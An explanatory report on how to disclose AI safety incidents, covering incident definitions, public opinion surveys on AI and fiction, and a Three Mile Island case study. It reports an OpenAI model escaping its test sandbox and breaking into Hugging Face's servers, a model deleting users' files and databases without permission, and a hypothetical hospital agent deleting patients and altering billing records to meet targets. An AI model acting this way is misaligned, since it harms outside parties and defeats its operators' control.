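# How to disclose a real AI safety incident to a public that knows AI disasters from fiction

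## What is an AI safety incident, and who needs to hear about it?

An AI safety incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour causes harm, or the system crosses a boundary that its operators set and affects people or computers outside. Disclosure means telling people outside the organisation about the incident, whether that is a regulator, the people it affected, or everyone.

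The term "AI safety incident" is new, and specialists disagree about how much it covers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws on three public databases for 9,001 events between January 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Despite the thousands of earlier events, Logan Graham of the AI developer Anthropic told colleagues to remember this one as the "first true AI safety incident" (ABC7, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, 2026). Graham was evidently using the term more narrowly, to mean a system getting past its operators' limits and reaching someone else's computers.

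### A few terms

An AI model is a computer program that takes in something, such as text or an image, and produces a prediction, a classification or new material. Most current models learn to do this from data rather than from rules written by hand, which is one reason developers cannot always foresee what a model will do. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives creating files and taking actions on the web as examples. An agent with a password and a network connection can delete a database, while a chatbot without tools can only produce text, even if that text is threatening.

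An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, where it fails and what effects it might have. When the test involves an agent that runs code, testers normally put it in a sandbox. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines this as a restricted environment that prevents software from using system resources without authorisation. Sandboxes vary in what they restrict, and *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates three kinds of restriction: on the tools a model may use, on its access to the computer that runs the test, and on its connections to other machines, including the internet. AISI also runs tests specifically to see whether an agent can get out of its sandbox, and an "escape" in one of these is an outcome the test was designed to detect.

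Misalignment is behaviour by an AI system that departs from what its developers or users intended. It does not require malice or awareness. For example, an agent that shortens a queue by deleting people from it is misaligned in this sense.

The term "loss of control" is harder to use in public. It means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, but formal definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits it to systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it much more broadly, including behaviour that deviates from rules set by human operators. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared such definitions, found no agreement and proposed three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience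 and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the example. A spokesperson who says "we lost control of the system for an hour" means a deviation, but many listeners will think of strict loss of control.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

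The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and depend on whether harm has happened. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The paper also defines two more severe categories. Serious incidents include those that cause deaths, and AI disasters disrupt a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

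A case from July 2026 shows the difference between a hazard and an incident. Developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. The OECD classed this as an incident in its public monitor entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, because the loss had occurred. OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand, and under the OECD's definitions such a warning concerns a hazard.

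A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts a "near harm event" as an incident, so the same event can be a hazard in one system and an incident in the other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that the OECD monitor's filters also let through articles that describe a general pattern or a potential vulnerability rather than a specific event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether a recurring fault is one incident or many. Anyone who reports that incidents have doubled should say which definition they used to count them.

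### Four events behind one headline

Suppose a company makes an agent that manages waiting lists and patient records for hospitals, and a newspaper runs the headline "AI tampers with hospital records". The headline could refer to at least four different events.

The incident may be harm caused by a deployed product that failed in ordinary use. For example, a manager asks the agent to shorten the waiting list for scans, the agent removes forty patients from it, and one of them gets a diagnosis two months late. If a clerk had restored the list before anyone lost an appointment, the incident would have been a near miss, though one that put real patients at risk.

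Somebody may also have misused the agent. For example, a man with a stolen staff password tells it to add a painkiller prescription to his own file, and it does. The OECD counts this as an AI incident because its definition of "use" includes intentional misuse. But most people would consider it a borderline AI safety incident, since the system did what its user asked and the remedy is largely password security, better safeguards and policing.

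A test finding is dangerous behaviour that appears only in a staged evaluation and affects no one outside it. For example, a company's testers might fill a sandbox with invented patients, forbid the agent to change the billing records, and set it a target that it can reach only by changing them. If the agent changes the records, that behaviour is a test finding. It can be important evidence of a hazard, but the company has no real patients to notify.

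Now suppose an engineer setting up that test leaves the sandbox connected to a customer's server, and the agent alters real people's billing records, so that an internal test affects people outside the company. The company has not yet released the product, but that doesn't change the classification because, as Perset and Aranda note, developing a system can cause harm before broad deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face was an event of this kind.

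### Who can use the news

If the test did reach the real server, the patients and the hospital need to hear first, because they can immediately check the records, undo wrong charges and ask for compensation. Telling them also helps the company find out what happened, since they can see things it cannot. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a developer observes the dangerous event but cannot see the harm, which happens in other people's systems. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

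Security defenders, the people who protect computer networks, need to know which account the agent used, which flaw let it in, and what traces it left. These details would mean nothing to a patient, but defenders can use them to search their own logs and fix the same flaw. Other developers can test their own agents for the same behaviour. They would also learn from near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although mature high-risk industries do this routinely.

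Regulators can compare events across companies, order changes and respond to dangers that no single firm can handle. But the public may not hear about the incidents reported to them. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public.

Investors who learn of an incident can reprice a company's shares or press its managers to change course. Company filings often omit the types of risk behind AI incidents, even though US-listed companies must disclose material risks and face liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to the filings of 328 companies by type of risk. For 1,901 incidents they had filings from both before and after the event, and half of these incidents involved a type of risk that the company never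 disclosed. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to elections. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so filings can omit harm that never costs the company money.

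The last and largest audience is the general public, which can do the least about an incident, since most people cannot patch a server or correct a hospital record. They can still decide whether to use the product, whether to believe the company next time and what to ask of their representatives. To make these decisions they need to know which of the four events took place, and technical detail will not help them much without that.

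### What disclosure is for

An announcement can warn people, help others learn, account for a failure or correct false reports. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus about which purpose incident reports should serve, and the purpose determines what they should contain. A warning needs to come quickly and tell people what to do, while a report meant to help others learn has to explain the causes, which take longer to establish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that reporting also pushes developers towards safer practice. Allmendinger and colleagues cite some evidence for this from American mining, where injuries became less common once companies had to include safety records in their reports to investors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that reports can reveal kinds of harm that no regulator had thought to ask about.

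Correcting false reports matters because mistakes spread fast. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds", though nobody had done a study. The press could presumably misreport a sandbox test as an attack on a hospital in the same way.

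These purposes can conflict. To prevent a repeat, investigators need the engineer who left the sandbox connected to tell them everything, including the skipped check, the deadline, and the colleague who said it would be fine. The engineer will tell them more readily if nobody will use the answers as grounds for dismissal. The patients whose records changed want to know who was responsible and what the company did about it, and they have a fair claim to an answer. But if the company publishes the interview to satisfy them, the next engineer will probably say less. International aviation rules put learning first and, as Gomez and colleagues note, require investigations of near misses on a no-blame principle. Patients who have been harmed might reasonably find that inadequate, so a company that follows aviation's example still needs another way to account for the failure.

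### The stories that listeners already know

A doom narrative is a widely known story in which AI escapes human control and destroys or rules humanity. Its precursor is Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a scientist makes a living creature and abandons it, and the creature takes revenge by killing people he loves. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reads the astronauts' lips and starts killing them. Skynet, from *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is a military computer network that becomes self-aware, treats humanity as a threat and starts a nuclear war that kills three billion people.

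Newer versions are meant as serious arguments or forecasts. The best known is probably "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In one of its two endings, AI systems wipe out humanity. Morris (2026), in *VET*, groups such writing under the name "AI Doom" and warns that media versions of it may lead the public to overestimate both what AI can do and the odds of very improbable events. Those odds are disputed. Morris also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found the field, has put the chance of doom at 10%, 20% or even 50%.

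Comparing an incident with these stories can make a small event seem huge or a serious one seem unreal, which is a problem for whoever writes the announcement. Stix and colleagues see both dangers in loose talk of loss of control. People raise false alarms over lesser events, and the public then comes to regard the real threat as remote and speculative. If someone calls the hospital agent's sandbox test "Skynet", an exercise with invented patients sounds like the opening of a war. When the agent reaches the real server, a listener who compares the news with the film may conclude that nothing much happened, because no machine has become conscious and nobody has died. Yet real patients have false entries in their records, and the company cannot yet say how many.

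## Does fiction change how people understand real events?

Many people who work on AI or on weapons believe that films have taught the public to fear intelligent machines. The defence analyst Paul Scharre wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons "if science fiction had not primed us with visions of killer robots", according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018). Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly complained that popular culture gives people polarised views of AI and distracts them from what it can do now. These are impressions rather than measurements, and Bode et al. (2024) point out in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers have mostly catalogued the stories and know relatively little about whether they influence the public.

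Existing studies suggest that fiction has a weaker effect than Scharre's question implies. People mention films when they hear about an AI incident, but reminding them of films does not seem to change most people's opinions.

### How a story could affect a listener

Researchers have proposed several ways fiction might shape people's reactions to real news, and each leads to a different prediction about how someone will react to hearing of an AI incident.

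Priming is the effect of earlier exposure on which ideas come to mind when people judge something new. It works together with the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Drezner applies this to AI in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. History contains very few cases of a new technology threatening everyone, so people who want an example take one from fiction. Experts also draw on fiction. Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, referred to *Jurassic Park* in a newspaper essay about AI's dangers.

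If fiction affects people mainly through priming, someone who hears that the hospital agent changed real patients' bills will think of Skynet at once and overrate the danger because the example is so vivid. A picture of a metal skeleton above the article would be enough to cause this, even in someone who has not seen *The Terminator*. But the effect should be brief, and a person who reads the same news without the picture should be calmer.

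People absorbed in a film picture its events, feel for its characters and rarely argue with it. They may come away with some of its assumptions about how the world works, even though they know it is fiction. After an AI incident, this would probably affect how people explain the event more than how alarmed they are. Someone who has watched HAL 9000 deceive a crew may assume that the hospital agent altered the bills to hide something or to protect itself, when it was only trying to reach a billing target. A passing reminder of such a film would not have this effect on someone who had never watched one.

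Cultivation is slower still. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed the idea from studies of television. He argued that years of similar stories gradually shape what people consider normal, so a single film hardly matters. If he is right, heavy viewers of science fiction would already distrust AI before any incident and interpret the news accordingly, while light viewers would not. A company can choose its words and pictures carefully to avoid priming people, but it can't undo the effects of years of viewing with one announcement.

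### The killer-robots experiment

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation and summarised the results in Good Authority, a politics website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons and which hit films and franchises they had seen from a list, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that the films were fresh in their minds when they gave their views. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's views.

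Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. This is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one, because two random groups of 500 can easily differ by five or six percentage points by chance. In an earlier survey, Carpenter similarly found that support for a campaign against the weapons did not depend on whether its name included the words "killer robots".

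Young and Carpenter did find that the most devoted science fiction fans, who had seen many of the films, were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if they answered the film questions first. The researchers randomized who got the film questions first, so the reminder itself probably strengthened the fans' opposition, though the group was small and results from small subgroups often fail to replicate. The link between being a fan and opposing the weapons is weaker evidence of cause, because people chose for themselves which films to watch. Years of films may have made them wary of armed machines, as cultivation theory predicts, or people who are already wary may enjoy films about them.

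When the survey let people explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Respondents instead wrote about moral objections to letting a machine decide to kill, and about how the weapons might behave in battle. Young and Carpenter conclude that most of the opposition is a reaction to the weapons themselves.

Context can still change opinions. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz replied to Carpenter that support for the weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. The two sets of results are compatible, since a reason to want the weapons changed people's minds even though a frightening name did not. If the same is true of AI incidents, a newspaper that writes "Skynet" may affect public opinion less than one that misreports the cause. Whether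 it is true is very uncertain, because the surveys asked about weapons designed to kill, unlike a billing agent.

### Films, headlines and lasting effects

Some films seem to have influenced public opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, as one that made people care more about its subject. Effects like this are hard to measure. Surveys before and after a broadcast may find a change in opinion, but news coverage and arguments about the film may have contributed to it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also mislead, because people who bought tickets for *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about sudden climate disaster, may already have been more worried about the climate.

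Even if *The Day After* did change minds, a film about AI might not, because nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the 1983 audience could connect nuclear war to real events. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

Experiments avoid the problem that people choose what they watch, because the researchers assign it. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, which is set in oppressive or ruined societies. Such stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They did not reduce people's trust in politics or their confidence that they could influence it, contrary to the conventional view. So fiction can change attitudes, but it is risky to guess which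 ones.

The largest experiments on AI doom narratives used news headlines instead of fiction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They recruited 10,800 people through an online panel for three studies. In each study, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would all read alike.

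The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses and corrected for the fact that some would look true by chance. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after the correction.

| What people rated | Study 1: 3,000 in the US | Study 2: 3,000 in the US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 in the US |
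|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28 (scale of 1 to 5) | – | +0.25 (1 to 5); +0.31* (1 to 10) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18 (1 to 5) | – | +0.12* (1 to 5); +0.14* (1 to 10) |
| Impact of immediate harms | – | −0.42* (1 to 10) | +0.11* (1 to 10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | – | +0.36* (1 to 10) | +0.07* (1 to 10) |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence that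 doom narratives do not distract individuals, but adds that they might still distract institutions, for example in decisions about which research to fund.

This is fairly good news for the hospital's patients. A reader who sees a headline about extinction next to the story of the altered bills may come to see AI as slightly more dangerous in general, but will probably still care about the bills. However, Hoes and Gilardi ran their studies in 2024, when no real case resembled the headlines, and reading five headlines is very different from watching a film.

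It is also unclear how long such effects last. They and Young and Carpenter each measured opinions in a single survey, so their results cannot show whether a change lasts into the following week. Cultivation is about changes over years, and the main support for it here is the correlation between watching science fiction and opposing autonomous weapons.

### American opinion in 2026

Americans were already uneasy about AI before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. The best evidence comes from probability surveys, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of accepting volunteers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two such surveys, the second of which ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. About 1,300 adults took part in each, and 1,241 answered both. In the spring, 42% expected AI's impact on the United States over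 the next ten years to be negative. By the summer 39% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The biggest change, which films are unlikely to explain, was in opposition to new data centres nearby, which rose from 49% to 61%.

Over a longer period, opinion had become more negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the figure had risen from 30% to 47% since 2023. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

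These numbers did not jump after July, which suggests that films had not left the public ready to panic at the first real incident. In a second poll, published on 30 September after weeks of warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, down two points from March.

Surveys that ask about the pace of AI show the same stability:

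- In February, 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- In May, 71% gave a similar answer to YouGov (2026).
- On 25–27 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, 63% told YouGov that it was advancing too quickly.
- In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported a figure of 64%.

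The pollsters used different wording and methods, and YouGov's respondents are volunteers, so a difference of a few points means little. A large rise in alarm would still have shown up.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, so some answered before the disclosure and others after it. The sample was not random, though the researchers set quotas and weighted the answers to match the population. Half of the respondents said they were worried about AI. The share who were angry about it had grown from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

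Many people tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, but people can believe a risk exists without giving it much thought. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) puts the share who see such a risk at about two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a similar result from a Politico poll, but "terrified" overstates it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

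None of these figures shows how many people had heard about the break-in. YouGov was well placed to ask, but the summary of its late-July poll, which covers the war in Iran, nuclear weapons and the name of the Defense Department, doesn't mention the incident. The flat numbers might therefore mean that the news did not frighten people or that they had not heard it.

### The focus groups that heard about the break-in

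Focus groups in the weeks after the disclosure provide some evidence that the news had not reached many people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it.

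Engagious looked for a persuasive case for regulating AI. Its script began with problems people already recognised, such as lost jobs, harm to children and threats to privacy. It then turned to possible catastrophes and ended with proposed laws, including a duty for AI companies to report incidents and a "kill switch" for crises.

In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the six proposed policy measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

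For the second round, Engagious dropped the three executives and used simple terms to tell the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like conjecture or scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. The firm had not expected to need a real example of harm, but concluded that using one made "a real difference".

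The participants also started talking about films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* (a 1986 horror film in which trucks and other machines attack people) and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The moderators apparently didn't ask for examples, but the second script acknowledged that the risks sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", and Engagious accepts that this may have put films in people's minds. It is impossible to say how many would have thought of them anyway.

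People in the first round had presumably grown up with the same films, yet the conservatives did not believe warnings that closely resembled the plots. In the second round a real event convinced people, and they may have used the films to describe what they had just heard. This is consistent with the films being easy to recall, but it doesn't suggest that they had made people believe in the danger beforehand.

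These groups can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and focus groups are normally too small to represent a population. There was no control group, such as one that heard the new script without the break-in. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes to the script, such as replacing the poorly received argument that AI makes people stupider with the more popular one that it is dehumanising. The participants also learned about the incident from a script written to persuade them, so their reactions are a poor guide to how people would react to a company's own statement.

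### Is the public "primed"?

The claim is reasonable if it means that people know the stories and will bring them up. Anyone who announces that an AI system escaped its sandbox should expect comparisons to Skynet within hours.

There is much less support for the stronger claim that films make people more afraid of real AI. If the public's fear came mainly from *The Terminator*, we would expect people to worry most about machines acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about this. But when Quinnipiac University asked people in September to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and only 33% about autonomous agents, even after two months of news about a rogue model. Voters also tend to worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control, according to Foundation for American Innovation's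 *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

Films might even make people less afraid. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that killer robots and heroic rescues make an AI takeover seem as fictional as a superhero villain, so audiences dismiss serious warnings. When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The paper does not show that films caused this result. The researchers also suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine, and either could explain the result on its own. But the conservatives in the first Engagious round did react the way the researchers suspect film audiences do.

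Many people also picture AI very differently from Skynet. In a survey from University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Knowledge of AI is patchy in general. When Rutgers University asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing. Someone who thinks AI only follows orders is more likely to respond to the hospital story by asking which employee told the agent to change the bills than by seeing the start of a machine uprising. A statement that addresses only people who are thinking of *The Terminator* will leave that person with the wrong idea of what happened.

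## What happened when a nuclear accident followed a film about one?

*The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear power station that nearly melts down, opened in American cinemas in March 1979. Twelve days later, an accident began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted. The film resembled the accident far more than *The Terminator* resembles any AI incident so far, so if a film can turn the public against a technology, the effect should show up here. Polls from the time suggest that the film changed little and that contradictory official statements probably did more to frighten people, although many writers say the film did turn the public against nuclear power.

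### The film and the industry's reply

In *The China Syndrome*, Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who happens to see a near accident at a Californian nuclear plant. The plant's owner dismisses it as a routine malfunction. An engineer who has discovered shoddy construction takes over the control room with a guard's pistol, and police kill him. The title comes from a 1960s joke among nuclear experts that an overheated core would melt through the plant's floor and carry on towards China. A physicist in the film warns that an accident could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable.

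The nuclear industry tried to rebut the film before the accident. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored but did not control, describes supporters of nuclear power sending information packets to news organisations. They accepted that a major accident could release a lot of radiation, but said such an accident was highly unlikely. An executive at one utility said the film had "no scientific credibility". According to The Sun's *Truth Is Stranger*, Carolina Power and Light wrote in its newsletter about a week before the accident that the film required "a suspension of disbelief".

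The industry had a point about the physics, since the core at Three Mile Island did not melt through the floor. But people who had read these rebuttals in mid-March had good reason to doubt the next reassurance from a power company.

### Day by day

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling water. Early on Wednesday 28 March, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and the fuel overheated.

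The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, played down the accident that day despite substantial evidence that it was serious. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, repeated the company's reassurances in the morning and had to correct them in the afternoon. On Thursday an NRC official told reporters that "the danger is over for people off site".

The next morning NRC staff misinterpreted a radiation reading taken above the plant and recommended an evacuation. Other officials then tried to withdraw the recommendation. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account from the local antinuclear group Three Mile Island Alert, describes what followed. Shortly after ten, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told Governor Richard Thornburgh by telephone that nobody needed to leave, but suggested that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. Thornburgh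 advised everyone within ten miles to stay inside, and later that day advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

A family living four miles from the plant might therefore have heard on Thursday that the danger was over, then on Friday that they should stay indoors, and later that day that their youngest child should leave the area. Each piece of advice had a reason, but the family would not have known what had changed. Hendrie, the chairman, did not know much more. In a meeting that Friday morning, he compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

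Thornburgh had asked Hendrie for a single expert to rely on, and the NRC sent Harold Denton, who ran its reactor regulation office. Denton reached the site on Friday afternoon and soon became the main source of technical information for the governor and the press.

Even so, the most alarming mistake came the following day, Saturday. The fuel's metal casing had reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, some of which had collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Some NRC experts feared that radiation was splitting the water and adding oxygen to the bubble, which could then explode. They were wrong, because with so much hydrogen present, any free oxygen would combine with it and turn back into water. But before they had established this, Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, discussed the bubble and a possible evacuation at a press conference. He was answering questions about an explosion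 away from the plant, even though the NRC now had a trusted expert there.

President Jimmy Carter visited on Sunday and toured the control room. By then specialists were concluding that the bubble could not explode, but the NRC was slow to confirm this. On Tuesday 3 April the federal health secretary, Joseph Califano, was still relying partly on outdated information about the bubble when he urged Pennsylvania to hand out potassium iodide. This drug stops the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, and the government had rushed about 236,000 bottles of it into production.

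State officials refused to distribute the drug. Federal guidelines recommended it for doses of 10,000 millirems, and the officials estimated that nobody could have received more than about 80. They also worried that handing it out would confuse people and might cause panic. On 6 April *The Washington Post* reported the decision under the headline "Power Firm, Pennsylvania Reject Anti-Cancer Medicine". The state had a good medical case, but many readers would have first learned of it from a story that made the decision sound callous.

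### Who left, and how much radiation they received

The governor's advice to leave covered no more than 3,400 people, according to Gunter, a campaigner against nuclear power, but far more left. *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980) summarised a telephone survey of about 1,500 households that the NRC had commissioned. The survey estimated that about 144,000 people left, or 39% of those living within 15 miles. On average they travelled 100 miles and stayed away for five days, mostly with friends or relatives. Other surveys gave somewhat larger estimates, and Gunter puts the number at up to 200,000 out to 25 miles.

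For each person the governor advised to leave, more than forty people left. Families leaving together explain some of the difference, because a three-year-old cannot evacuate alone and parents would have taken their other children too. But even if everyone he advised to leave had taken four relatives, that would account for only 17,000 people. Most of the others had decided for themselves that officials were too reluctant to tell people to leave. Still, about six in ten people within 15 miles stayed.

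The doses turned out to be small. People within five miles received an average of about 9 millirems. Someone standing unprotected at the edge of the site throughout the accident would have received at most 100 millirems, roughly what people in the area get from natural sources in a year. One projection was a single extra cancer death over the lifetimes of the more than two million people living within 50 miles. Some critics doubted the measurements because the plant had few instruments around it in the first days, and Walker notes that scientists also disagreed about the risks of low doses.

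Investigators concluded that the most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. It was worst among people within five miles of the plant, families with preschool children and plant workers. The governor's advice had singled out young children, which may have added to their parents' distress, though those parents had more reason to worry anyway.

### Where the wrong information came from

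Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. It examined, among other things, whether officials and the press had respected the public's right to information, and concluded that both had served the public poorly. It found no systematic cover-up. Some officials were themselves confused about the facts, and others disagreed with one another.

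The utility minimised the accident on the first day, and later in the week the NRC was the source of exaggerated stories. Officials made claims about radiation that the facts did not justify, including warnings of large releases to come, but they never fully told the public how badly they thought the core was damaged.

The Kemeny Commission also criticised how officials briefed reporters. Some briefers lacked the expertise to explain the accident and had no access to anyone who could. The experts often used jargon that reporters found very hard to follow. To reduce the confusion, the authorities told a number of other potential sources to stop giving out information. This helped somewhat, but reporters could no longer check what they heard against a second source, as they normally would. An arrangement like the one around Denton therefore depends heavily on the spokesperson being right.

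The commission found that the media had generally tried to be balanced, with a few notable examples of irresponsible reporting and some sensational pictures. Its main complaint was that even reporters from major national outlets often did not know enough science. Many stories about radiation releases were so garbled that they were useless. Curtis Wilkie, who covered the accident for *The Boston Globe*, was harsher. In The Nation's *Grace Under Pressure in Harrisburg*, he complained that journalists were accepting whatever the public relations staff told them. If he was right, many of the errors in the newspapers came from the officials.

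### Did the film cause the fear?

Some later writers are certain that *The China Syndrome* hurt nuclear power. Birth.Movies.Death. titled a 2019 article *How THE CHINA SYNDROME Brought Down The Nuclear Power Industry*, and Gizmodo's *1979* blames the film for America's continuing reliance on coal. At the time, a reviewer wrote in *The Progressive* that the film could cripple two decades of pro-nuclear advertising.

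The film may have influenced how the public saw the accident. It was showing in more than 600 cinemas, and in its story a power company lies about an accident to protect its profits. When Metropolitan Edison played down a real accident, the film's audience already had an explanation for the news. A critic in the film journal Jump Cut argued soon afterwards that the news media had treated the timing as a curious coincidence and ignored the film's influence on public attitudes. *Rotten to the Core* (Shaw, 2013) also examines the film's role in framing the accident for the public.

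The main polls cannot separate the film's effect on support for nuclear power from the accident's, because none was taken in the twelve days between the two. In polls for *The New York Times* and CBS, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979, after both events. Those figures leave out 1978, and Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which reviewed more than forty polls, found that opposition was already rising before either event.

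| Question | July 1977 | October 1978 | April 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept a nuclear plant in their community | 55% | 35% | 38% |
| Would oppose one | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Think nuclear plants are very or somewhat safe | – | 64% | 67% |
| Think they are "not so safe" | – | 28% | 30% |

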